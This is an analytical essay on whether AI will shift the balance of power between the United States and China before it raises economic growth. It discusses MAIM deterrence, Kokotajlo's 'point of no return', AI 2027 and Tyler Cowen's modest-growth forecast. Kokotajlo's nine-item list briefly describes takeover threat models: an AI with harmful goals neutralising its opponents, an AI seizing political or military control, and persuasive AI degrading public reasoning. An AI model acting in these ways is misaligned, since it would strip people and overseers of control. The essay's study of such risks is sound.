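The proposal has attracted several objections, many of which Michael Mazarr collects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a project at RAND, an American research institute:

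- Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible.
- No obvious threshold separates an acceptable project from a dangerous one, and intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war.
- A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked might be able to block the attack.
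- Each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough and might strike by mistake.

Mazarr also thinks the comparison with mutual assured destruction is backwards. Deterrence worked in the Cold War because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. This is a strong objection to the top of MAIM's escalation ladder, where states bomb data centres. Just as a second-strike capability protects a weaker nuclear state from a leader in AI, the leader's own capability protects its data centres, because bombing them would risk nuclear retaliation.

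The objection is weaker against covert sabotage, which states have used before. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, and argue that training runs are unpredictable enough for an attack to pass as an ordinary fault. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a fault will not be deterred by it, even if its project is delayed.

AI could also improve surveillance so much that covert sabotage stops working, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the three writers on the triple risk. That would leave only the threat of missile attack, a dangerously unstable situation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a regime of threatened sabotage may arise by default, but that its stability would depend on each side being able to see and disrupt what the other is doing.

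The proposal also assumes that China expects to lose badly if America reaches superintelligence first. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists this as the first premise and defines losing badly as the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China's status as a great power. Mazarr says that, by most reports, Chinese experts see no such moment approaching and think that applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

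Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own infrastructure better able to survive an attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate. His plan would be much less reassuring if progress were sudden.

Rendall and colleagues are more worried about the race itself. They identify three risks, two of them familiar from earlier arms races. A country might lose, it might provoke a war, or people might lose control of the AI, in which case no country would hold the power it brought. The paper recommends sharing safety research with rivals, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

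### Where the comparison fails

A nuclear warhead produces nothing, but an AI system that can plan an attack may also be able to write software or run a warehouse. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents to do the work of skilled employees, so that a country's economic power would depend on how many advanced chips it has. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also allows for either a "wonder weapon" or a surge of growth that shifts the balance of power.

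AI companies also have to sell what they build, whereas the Manhattan Project did not have to earn anything. Congressional leaders funded it without knowing what it was for. Ferguson discusses a scenario in which four American companies invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. Even the lower figure is about $800 billion a year, or roughly 2.5 percent of American output, six times the share that the Manhattan Project took in its most expensive year. He reports an estimate that the higher figure would require $2.7 trillion in revenue.

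That revenue would not require faster growth, since customers could pay for AI with money they now spend on wages. But if AI proved of little use to ordinary firms, investors would stop funding it, and the models that armies rely on would improve more slowly. The government could pay instead, though the cost would be far larger than in 1942. The bomb's military value did not depend on its commercial value in this way.

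AI also spreads as software. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb, while Ferguson cites an estimate by the AI company Anthropic that others would match Mythos, its model for finding security flaws, within six to eighteen months. Brundage expects other states to stay close behind the United States because AI companies cannot yet stop determined governments from stealing their models. Limited computing power to run the stolen models would hold those states back.

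Chips are the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium, and Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track them as carefully. But more warheads add little once a state can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas each additional chip lets a country run more copies of an AI system. Anthropic claims that tighter export controls could give America about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI industry. A lead of that size could matter even if both countries had equally good models, though China would still have its 600 nuclear warheads.

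## Forecasts that power will shift before output rises

The atomic bomb changed the balance of power between states but added almost nothing to economic growth. Some forecasters expect AI to transform both, starting with power. They think GDP figures could still look ordinary when it is already too late to change who will be in charge.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that people could lose control of the future to AI years before world economic growth sped up. He called this a strong opinion, "lightly held", and accepted that growth might speed up first.

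### Measuring AI progress by growth

Kokotajlo objected to two definitions that many AI forecasters had adopted. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. Ten times the recent growth rate is about 30 percent a year, the threshold for explosive growth.

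The other definition came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and concerned "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubled within some four-year period before the first one-year doubling began. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown. He expected a slow takeoff because, as he argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), before anybody builds an overwhelmingly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already worth a great deal of money.

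Cotra's definition depends on what software could do, while Christiano's depends on what the economy does, so if firms took ten years to adopt a new technology, Christiano's date would change but Cotra's would not.

Kokotajlo thought both definitions focused on the wrong event. He wanted to know when people would lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, which he called the point of no return, and he thought growth was only loosely related to it.

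Kokotajlo also reported that people had told him that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2032 should give nearly the same chance to 8 percent world growth by 2025, because progress is usually gradual. World growth in 2025 was a little over 3 percent, which is a reason to expect transformative AI later if they are right, but says very little about its timing if his own argument is right.

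### Nine ways control could pass first

Kokotajlo's argument starts from causes. Faster growth would be an effect of better AI, and so would a point of no return. But different abilities might produce each effect, and each might follow its cause after a different delay. The two would arrive together only if the abilities and the delays were both similar, and he saw no reason to assume that. He then listed ways in which control could pass first:

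1. AI improves at every important skill at about the same time, so it goes quickly from being of little use to outperforming people. Output soars shortly after control is gone.
2. An AI system takes over politically or militarily. The skills for this may be easier to develop than the skills for transforming an economy, and the takeover may take less time.
3. An AI system with harmful goals only neutralises its opponents. Kokotajlo thought this would be easy, because the opponents were a small group of researchers whom officials mostly ignored already.
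4. People who dismiss the risks of AI use it to win the argument. The AI in this case is just a tool.
5. Rival superpowers hoard their best AI. It could raise growth, but nobody can buy it.
6. AI that is good at persuasion damages public reasoning so badly that society can no longer deal with the problem.
7. Somebody causes a global catastrophe, which is easier than speeding up the world economy. Kokotajlo counted dozens of actors who could already do the first and none who could do the second.
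8. AI speeds up research so much that, by the time one generation of tools has raised growth, a later and more dangerous generation already exists.
9. Something happens that he had not thought of.

This list is about people losing control, often to AI itself, and only part of it concerns which countries hold power. The sixth and seventh items hurt everyone and do not necessarily give any state an advantage over its rivals. The second, fourth and fifth matter most for a contest between states.

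The best argument on the list, under the second item, is about cost. The most capable AI is usually very expensive at first. To automate millions of jobs, AI has to be cheaper than the people who do them, but a single system that advised a government could be worth having at a million dollars a day. That is $365 million a year, well under a thousandth of American defence spending. A state could therefore afford AI for strategy or intelligence work long before an ordinary firm could afford it for accounting.

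Kokotajlo also thought that new products, robots and factories would take years to build, whereas wars and political struggles can end sooner. This argument is more convincing for politics and computer attacks than for wars, which also depend on factories.

### The conquests before 1700

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonial expansion. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the world's oceans. But world output seemed to be on much the same path it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until about 1850. Kokotajlo concluded that by 1700 it was already fairly clear which part of the world would dominate.

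Christiano disputed the growth figures using estimates of population, which tracked output closely in poor farming societies. Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39 percent between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76 percent between 1700 and 1820. World population also grew about twice as fast between 1500 and 1700 as in the five centuries before. Christiano thought things were already "blowing up" by 1700, and that the conquests therefore happened during the acceleration. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought, and agreed that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better guide than world output.

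The claim about power is also questionable. By Maddison's figures, India and China produced nearly half of the world's output in 1700, and Europeans controlled neither. The English East India Company had fought the Mughal Empire in the 1680s, lost, and paid a fine to resume trading. Britain first forced terms on China in the First Opium War, when Britain's industrial revolution was well under way. Europeans thus gained power over the largest economies during or after industrial growth, though they had gained power over the Americas long before it.

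Mexico is also a poor example of what technology alone can do. Kokotajlo and Lifland note in a footnote to their later scenario that Cortés destroyed the Aztec capital with an army of mostly local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the city's population before it fell. Kokotajlo himself warned against relying heavily on such analogies.

### Other objections

In the version of the essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group where he then worked, Kokotajlo considered the objection that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to take control, so some growth should come first. He replied that growth speeds up only when technology automates an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30 percent. By then, AI might well be able to do enough of them to make at least one kind of takeover possible.

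The 30 percent figure is only an illustration, and the reply depends on what work the first 30 percent includes. If it were mostly bookkeeping and customer service, it would be worth a lot of money but give nobody much power. Software is different because the skills needed to build a banking system are close to those needed to break into one.

Kokotajlo more readily accepted another suggestion, that the stock market value of AI companies would be a much better signal than world output. Share prices can rise years before GDP does because investors pay for expected profits. But it is hard to tell from share prices whether an AI system could win a war.

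In the comments on the essay, the researcher Matthew Barnett further supported Kokotajlo by quoting a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. They explain that a new general-purpose technology can reduce output at first, because firms have to pay for reorganising before they gain anything.

Christiano remained unpersuaded. In a later review of his own essay, Kokotajlo reported Christiano telling him that AI products would take far less time to develop than earlier products did, so companies could deploy each generation widely, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before a much better one appeared. They disagree largely about whether companies can adopt AI as fast as it improves. The slow spread of electricity supports Kokotajlo's view, but Christiano's would be more plausible if AI could do the work needed to adopt it.

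### A decisive lead from gradual progress

Many people who expect gradual progress also expect no single winner, since rivals would always be close behind. Kokotajlo disputed this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

During the Industrial Revolution, a country thirty years ahead of its rivals in technology would have been very hard to resist. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would create the same gap, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of less than four months would. Leads of that length are not rare; the United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union.

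But imitation could speed up too. If rivals copied ideas, hired away staff and stole designs 10 times faster as well, the usual thirty-year lead would shrink to three years, and the leader would be no further ahead in technology than before. Criticism, especially from Christiano, later led Kokotajlo to say that his original argument contained a big mistake. He still thought that spying and leaks would speed up less than AI research, because they depend more on people. That is plausible if slow-moving bureaucracies do the copying, but less so if AI does it.

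Even if this argument succeeds, it leaves open whether power would shift before growth rises. It concerns how far ahead the leader gets, and a leader thirty years ahead in technology would probably also be growing fast.

### Why GDP may stay calm while AI surges

A surge in AI might not show up in GDP for a while because firms take time to adopt it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2017), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, treats such delays as the main reason impressive AI had not yet raised productivity. Kokotajlo recommended the paper in reply to Barnett.

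Regulation can add to the delay. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short forum post, describes a world where AI tools are very strong but people are not much richer, because governments keep the tools out of housing and medicine. Kokotajlo added a related possibility from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which red tape holds AI back until the AI is powerful enough to get past it by itself.

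There is also a measurement problem that adoption would not remove. Statisticians measure real growth by adding up quantities of very different goods, each weighted by its price. When a good's price collapses, later increases in its quantity add very little to measured growth.

Suppose an economy spends $20 of every $100 on software work and $80 on everything else. AI raises the amount of software work a hundredfold and cuts its price to one five-hundredth of its previous level, while the output and prices of everything else stay the same. Spending on software work falls from $20 to $4. The economy's measured growth depends heavily on the prices used to value its output.

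| Prices used to add up output | Output afterwards, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| The old prices | 20.8 |
| The new prices | 1.05 |
| Prices updated step by step during the change | about 1.65 |

American statisticians use a method close to the one in the last row. They compare each year with the next, using a mix of both years' prices, and chain the results together. If the change took twenty years, they would record growth of about 2.5 percent a year, even though the economy would be doing a hundred times as much software work by the end.

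In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that the long, smooth growth of real GDP is almost no evidence that AI progress will be smooth, because the index keeps shifting its weight towards goods and services that technology has not transformed. He suggested looking at GDP in old prices instead. Today's GDP at 1960 prices would give someone in 1960 a rough idea of how strange the present is.

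The economist Philip Trammell, who has made a similar argument about GDP and AI, doubts that measuring GDP at old prices would solve the problem. If someone found a way to make caviar very cheaply, and then a car that ran on caviar, GDP at this year's prices would rise enormously while daily life changed little. He thinks a well-chosen index might track the abilities that matter for geopolitics, but he did not offer one.

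GDP is still a reasonable guide to living standards in this example, because the economy has no more houses or meals than before. It is a worse guide to power, because the extra software work might include finding flaws in a rival's computer networks, and statisticians would count that work at its new, very low price.

But the effect hides a boom only if people spend a smaller share of their money on the things AI makes cheap, and only while other goods stay scarce. If robots made houses and food cheap as well, the index would have nothing left to shift towards, and measured growth would be enormous.

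### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman AI soon afterwards. He wrote that a lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence could bring a military advantage as decisive as the American-led coalition's over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Fewer than 300 coalition soldiers died, compared with tens of thousands of Iraqis on the figures he uses. Aschenbrenner stresses that the coalition's technology, which included guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, was perhaps only a few decades ahead. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of research into a few years, so even a short lead would leave its holder far ahead in technology. Kokotajlo's 2019 essay makes a similar argument.

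But the coalition won with weapons it had already built in large numbers. The F-117 stealth aircraft, for example, had entered service in 1983. A country two years ahead in AI might have designed much better weapons without having had time to produce them. It would first need to build factories on a scale that would noticeably raise GDP. The Gulf War also had a limited political result. Iraq left Kuwait, as the coalition demanded, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

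Aschenbrenner has a partial answer to the production problem. He suggests that early superintelligence might disable an enemy's forces by hacking, before there were many robots. He also expects the factories to be built, and thinks growth could reach 30 percent a year or more once AI and robots can do all human work, with output perhaps doubling several times in a single year. Regulation and other social obstacles, such as rules requiring human doctors and lawyers, could delay this.

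He therefore expects power to shift first and growth to follow. He expects the economic effects to arrive suddenly. Companies would still be working out how to use one generation of AI when a far better one made that effort unnecessary, because it would work like an ordinary remote employee and need little adapting.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of his predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong and four undecided. The wrong one was that open models, which anyone can download, would fade away. If rivals can download models not far behind the best ones, a lead of two or three years is hard to keep, and the analogy with Iraq weakens.

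### *AI 2027*, month by month

The most detailed forecast of the sequence is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a story about how AI might develop from mid-2025 onwards. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain makes most of its gains by using AI to speed up AI research, and it keeps its best models to itself for months at a time.

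The table sets the political and military events beside the economic ones.

| Date in the story | Political and military events | Output and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | The US Defense Department buys much more cyber and research work from OpenBrain | AI takes some jobs, and the stock market has risen 30 percent in a year |
| February 2027 | Officials see a critical advantage in cyberwarfare, and the two countries move forces around Taiwan | OpenBrain does not release its new model |
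| May 2027 | The president sees a still better model, and OpenBrain staff need security clearances | OpenBrain still releases neither model, which delays job losses |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain has enough support from the president to block new regulation | OpenBrain sells a cheaper version, and hiring of new programmers nearly stops |
| August 2027 | The White House tightens chip controls and asks for a plan to strike Chinese data centres | The stock market is in a historic boom |
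| October 2027 | Officials join a committee that oversees OpenBrain | AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment is up one percentage point in a year |

By October in Kokotajlo and Lifland's story, the US government has spent months planning for a military contest over AI, while unemployment remains within its normal range. Economists still disagree about what AI is doing to jobs.

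The table mostly shows governments preparing for a shift in power, rather than the shift itself. The president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent in February 2027, but they do no serious immediate damage, and China is still about two months behind in September. The US government gains power over OpenBrain, but that is power within one country. By Dahl's test, the balance between the two countries changes only when one of them does something it would not otherwise have done.

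That happens in November 2027, in one of the story's two endings. China's leader fears that American AI could bring down his government and offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the United States refuses. By December, GDP is "ballooning", and by the middle of 2028 its growth is "stratospheric". The story describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people still had a plausible chance of controlling their future. The boom therefore comes about one month after China's offer and ten months after the first alarm in Washington, in February.

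Events follow a similar order in the other ending. The government merges the computing power of the leading American companies in November. By February 2028 its cyber operations are slowing the Chinese project by 40 percent, and an economic boom comes afterward.

Both endings include an extreme economic boom. In the first, American and Chinese factories are making a million new robots a month by the end of 2028, and growth speeds up about thirtyfold within a few years. The authors assume that the economy normally doubles in twenty years, so it would now double in about eight months. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, forecasts that AI will have automated most of the economy by about 2029.

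*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by Kokotajlo's own organisation, the AI Futures Project, found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75 percent, but the graders trusted that figure less. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. Before counting any help from AI itself, the graders expect it to take longer, because computing power and research staff will grow more slowly. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is now the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

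These grades measure how fast AI is improving. They can't yet show whether power will shift before growth rises, because the 2025 part of the story contains little about either. On the blog Second Thoughts, someone who appears to have worked on the grading wrote that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the story. Commercial use is therefore ahead of the story while other measures are behind it, which is slightly closer to Christiano's picture than to Kokotajlo's, though revenue can rise without GDP growing any faster.

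### RAND's scenarios

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight possible futures and who gains in each, but it gives no odds and does not forecast that power will shift before output rises. In some futures the United States or its rivals come out ahead, and in others no government does. The report gives most weight to whether a few governments and companies control AGI development or many actors do.

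*AI 2027* assumes that one American company and one Chinese company hold nearly all of the important AI, so the two countries' governments can take charge quickly. If a dozen comparable developers in several countries had the same technology, it could produce the same boom but a much smaller shift in power. The forecast that power will shift before output rises depends on AI being concentrated in a few companies, as well as on slow adoption.

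### How long the gap could last

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both expect very high growth to arrive after power has shifted. In his 2020 essay, Kokotajlo gave two examples in which growth is a bad guide to takeoff. In one, world growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without a period at 30 percent. In the other, the AI is so expensive, at $10,000 per hour of thinking, that growth responds slowly, though world output still doubles in four years, or grows about 19 percent a year.

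His more recent work also allows for very fast growth. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a 2026 interview with him, describe his team's proposal for a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Even under that slowdown, he thinks GDP might double every year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by economists at Anthropic, groups *AI 2027* with the literature on AGI-driven acceleration in growth, alongside its own most extreme scenario, in which GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030.

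These forecasts can therefore explain why GDP might look normal just before a large shift in power. They do not support the stronger claim that AI could decide power and leave growth low, which would require growth to stay near its old rate for twenty or thirty years after the shift. Kokotajlo's own analogy suggests a shorter gap. He estimated that world growth rose about 150 years after European dominance. In a future 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution, that gap would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years.

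Two of his nine scenarios could lengthen the gap. A global catastrophe would hold output down, though it might leave no state with much power. The more relevant scenario is hoarding, in which governments keep the best AI for their armies and intelligence services and forbid its sale. The United States did something similar with nuclear technology when it barred private companies from owning reactors between 1946 and 1954. That ban lasted only eight years, even though nuclear power was not very profitable. Banning the sale of AI that could do most jobs would cost far more, and any country that lifted its ban would start to grow faster than the rest.

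The forecasts also leave open whether high growth would last once it began. *AI 2027* describes the economy only until about 2030. If output doubled every year for four years and then returned to growing at 2 percent, the economy would be sixteen times as large, but this would be a large one-time increase in the level of output rather than sustained high growth. Whether high growth could continue depends on what would still be scarce after AI had done everything it could, not on whether power shifts before output rises.

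## Tyler Cowen's forecast of modest growth and high strategic stakes

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner expect an economic boom soon after power shifts. Tyler Cowen expects no boom but thinks the AI contest between the United States and China matters a great deal. He comes closer than most writers to predicting both modest growth and high strategic stakes, although his claims about power are milder than the phrase "arms race" suggests.

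### Why he expects half a point

In the February 2025 post that contains the forecast, Cowen gave cost disease as one reason to expect modest growth. The idea comes from the economists William Baumol and William Bowen. As some industries' products get cheaper, spending shifts towards the industries that do not improve. Cowen thinks these slow industries will adopt AI late or use it badly, and he suggested that anyone in the AI industry who doubts this sit in on a Faculty Senate meeting.

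TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), an automated summary of a January 2026 interview, lists the slow sectors as government, nonprofits, higher education and much of health care, which together make up about half of GDP. If that half gained nothing from AI, the other half would have to grow one percentage point faster each year to add half a point to overall growth. If the faster industries later shrank to a third of spending, they would have to grow 1.5 points faster to have the same effect.

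Cowen also expects people to limit what AI can achieve. Even if AI produced good drug ideas ten times as fast, the number of new drugs would still depend on how quickly the US Food and Drug Administration approved them. He cites the O-ring model, in which the worst performer determines a whole team's productivity. In teams that use AI, he expects the worst performer to be a human, which would waste much of the extra intelligence.

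This argument is weaker if AI can replace workers as well as help them. Drug approval might still be slow, because the law requires trials and trials have to wait for effects to appear in patients. It is less clear why an ordinary office would keep workers who slow it down.

Cowen's other main reason is that American growth has rarely strayed far from 2 percent a year. He admits he cannot explain this, but thinks anyone else who cannot should hesitate to forecast a very different rate. However, the steady American record began after industrialisation. Britain grew far more slowly during its industrial revolution, so the normal rate has changed at least once.

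He also noted that market prices did not point to a rapid transformation. But two months later, according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), he said that share prices did not reflect the danger AI posed to mid-tier software companies. Investors could be wrong about those companies and right about the whole economy, but such a mistake would make market prices weaker evidence against a rapid transformation.

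These reasons don't depend on AI being weak. Cowen wrote that his optimism about the technology matches the average of what he hears, often from people who work on it. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he said that the stronger AI is, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you".

His forecast has hardly changed since. In January 2026 he thought a full percentage point of extra growth was possible, but kept half a point as his central estimate. According to the description of a talk he gave that May, copied in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), growth would rise from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent.

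### What half a point amounts to

After thirty years, an economy growing at 2.5 percent a year is about 16 percent larger than one of the same initial size growing at 2 percent. The first reaches 2.10 times its starting size and the second 1.81 times. The gap is 5 percent after ten years and 28 percent after fifty.

Cowen told Sullivan and Finer that AI would not make the world very different in five years, but would change it radically in ten to fifteen. His growth forecast implies only about 8 percent more output after fifteen years. The two predictions are consistent if much of the change is in things that GDP measures badly. For example, he worries about the politics of a world in which people who once expected to become law partners earning $1.5 million a year instead earn $300,000 in the Houston energy industry.

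Even modest growth would help the government pay its debts. In the January interview, Cowen reportedly said that an extra percentage point of growth would cover the cost of servicing America's debt without inflation, while half a point might not be enough. Growth therefore has some bearing on power, since a government with less debt to service can spend more on its armed forces.

### His forecast among others

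Cowen's forecast of half a point is middling. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen estimates published between 2023 and 2025. The table below compares Cowen's with five of them, from Daron Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and the bank Goldman Sachs. Some forecast GDP and others productivity, so small differences mean little.

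| Forecast | Extra growth from AI, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 |
| Cowen, 2025 | 0.5 |
| OECD, 2025, for the countries most exposed to AI | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.68 to 1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 |

Cunningham's list also includes models in which AI automates most or all work, and these forecast much faster growth. One, by the research group Epoch AI, predicts growth of 30 percent a year by 2035, although the model's lead author says he does not expect that.

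Acemoglu estimated AI's productivity gain by multiplying four figures. AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, doing so would cut labour costs by 27 percent, and labour makes up 57 percent of costs. The result is a gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade. He gives 0.66 percent in one version of his paper and 0.71 percent in another. The 27 percent came from early studies of call-centre workers and writing tasks, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

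*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates the calculation with newer experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers, which found that each year of progress in the best models cut task time by 8 percent. The paper extrapolates this trend and assumes that firms automate every task AI can affect. It replaces Acemoglu's 27 percent with 175 percent and arrives at a productivity gain of 20 percent over ten years, or about 1.8 percentage points a year.

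That result is probably too high even on the paper's own assumptions. A gain of 175 percent means people work 2.75 times as fast, which saves 64 percent of their time. The same output would then cost about 7 percent less, or roughly 0.75 points a year, which is not far from Cowen's guess. The gain would be larger if firms bought more of the work once it became cheaper.

Many economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues share Cowen's combination of views. On average, they gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but their median growth forecast was only half a percentage point above the usual baseline, and AI need not explain the whole gap. Jones also expects modest growth for some time, though he wrote that AI "will likely be the most transformative technology of the modern era", as Conversable Economist reports.

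Economists were much less sure about the rapid scenario, which they gave a 14 percent chance. Their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s under that scenario was 3.5 percent, with a range of 1 to 7 percent, while AI experts' median was 5.3 percent. The survey contradicts Cunningham's argument that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how good AI will become.

The survey also asked about a "Manhattan Project for AI", with about $120 billion a year of federal spending. That is about 0.4 percent of American output, the same share the original Manhattan Project took in its most expensive year. Economists expected the new project to add 0.2 percentage points to growth by 2030, according to the institute's summary of the results by Karger and colleagues.

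### Surveys of growth and politics

Few surveys ask the same people about both growth and power. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey by Karger and colleagues, comes closest to doing so, with a panel that answers new questions every few weeks. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, rapid AI progress is associated with a doubling of GDP growth in advanced economies. The previous round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about the chance of democratic backsliding in the ten largest economies.

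Democratic backsliding concerns power inside a country, though, and a government could tighten its hold on its own people without gaining any advantage over its rivals. The survey by Karger and colleagues covered growth, jobs, wealth and policy, but not the balance of power between states. Some of the economists surveyed did say that geopolitics would hold growth down through trade wars and conflict. If they are right, rivalry over AI might be one reason growth stays modest.

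### What Cowen says about China

Cowen predicts a stalemate but still sees high strategic stakes. He told Sullivan and Finer that he would bet against a war between the great powers, but was far less confident that the United States would keep its position in Asia. He expects China to move on Taiwan in some way, perhaps by a blockade or by scaring insurers away from ships that trade with the island. He thinks the world would be much worse if China pushed the United States out of most of Asia.

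Cowen does not think better AI would let either the United States or China dominate. In the scenario he considers most likely, Chinese models stay about a year behind American ones, partly because Chinese companies train theirs on the output of American models. China also has more energy, which could put it ahead overall even with worse models. He gives a 10 percent chance to a different outcome, in which the Communist Party rejects AI as a threat to its rule and the United States gains a big lead.

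When Sullivan asked about decisive strategic advantage, Cowen replied that AI will always need people to steer and apply it, so progress will remain "a bit of a messy slog". He said that even if America got a large lead, it would gain perhaps two or three years in which it felt sure it could defend Taiwan. When Sullivan suggested using those years to sabotage Chinese AI, Cowen said China could disconnect its projects from global networks. He thought an advantage might achieve more against a country like Venezuela.

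Cowen sees a larger American gain in culture. The best AI models learned mostly from Western books and websites, so he thinks they reason like Westerners, and that a government that removed this Western influence would make its model much stupider. He called this "arguably the biggest soft power win in all of human history". By Dahl's test, the influence would count as power only if it changed how people in China or elsewhere acted, and Cowen said its overall effect was hard to predict.

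Cowen supported American export controls on chips and would keep them, but he expects them to become less useful over time. He is more firmly against pausing AI development. According to TBPN's summary of his 2025 interview, he said that there is no option to pause, and "I would rather be an American paperclip than a Chinese paperclip." The joke refers to a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

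In his "simple model of AI governance", published on Marginal Revolution (2026) in March, Cowen wrote that he trusts private companies with strong AI more than he trusts any American administration. But he expects that officials who felt they had no control would "lunge and take over the whole thing", so he wants to give them a limited, permanent role that is of some use for safety. His column that month, quoted on Marginal Revolution, argued for a mix of faster technology, capitalism, careful military procurement and anti-war scepticism about American power. He cited the Vietnam War as an example of the harm America can do.

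### Connecting the two views

Cowen's growth forecast and his views on China can be joined into one argument, but two of its steps go beyond what he says.

| Step | Does Cowen say it? |
|---|---|
| 1. AI becomes far more capable. | Yes |
| 2. Slow institutions limit the extra growth to about half a point a year. | Yes |
| 3. Individuals and start-ups can use AI well without waiting for those institutions. | Yes |
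| 4. Armed forces and intelligence agencies can also use it early, so AI strengthens states before it makes them much richer. | Only in part |
| 5. A lead in AI lasts for a few years at most. | Yes |
| 6. What states do during those years has lasting effects on the balance of power. | No, and he partly denies it |

The fourth step is difficult because Cowen counts government among the slow sectors. He once compared the big American defence contractors to state-owned enterprises. But he told Sullivan and Finer that start-ups such as Palantir and Anduril had got around the old system, and that the country had done better on defence than he expected. He also said that America still lacked enough shells and might need an emergency before it made them. Software could therefore improve America's armed forces well before factories did.

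The sixth step conflicts with his account of what a lead would achieve. Once China caught up, he said, the two countries would be back where they started, but with more destructive weapons. He pointed out that in the 1950s Americans considered bombing China to stop it from getting nuclear weapons, but never did.

But a temporary lead could matter more to China than to the United States. China wants to change the present arrangement in Asia, while America mostly wants to keep it and so could let a lead pass without using it. If China took control of Taiwan while America was behind, building better AI three years later would not by itself reverse that. This gives Cowen a reason to care about the contest without expecting anyone to win it.

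### Can the race matter if the prize is half a point?

Cowen's numbers imply that a lead in AI has very little economic value, too little for any government to risk a war over. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth in both countries, but China starts a year late because its models are a year behind, China would end up about 0.5 percent poorer than if it had kept pace. With a three-year delay, it would end up about 1.5 percent poorer.

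The best reply is that the stakes are military strength and influence, which growth figures barely measure. Nuclear weapons show that a technology can matter for power without adding much to output. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner wrote that AGI would be the most powerful weapon ever created. If he is right, its effect on GDP would be a poor guide to the stakes. But Cowen cannot simply adopt this argument, because he thinks a lead would give America little more than a few years of confidence over Taiwan.

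Cowen can argue that falling far behind China would do much more harm than a slight lead would do good. That is a reason to keep up, but not necessarily to go as fast as possible. According to the Lawfare article, a marginal advantage does not justify abandoning the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to other technologies.

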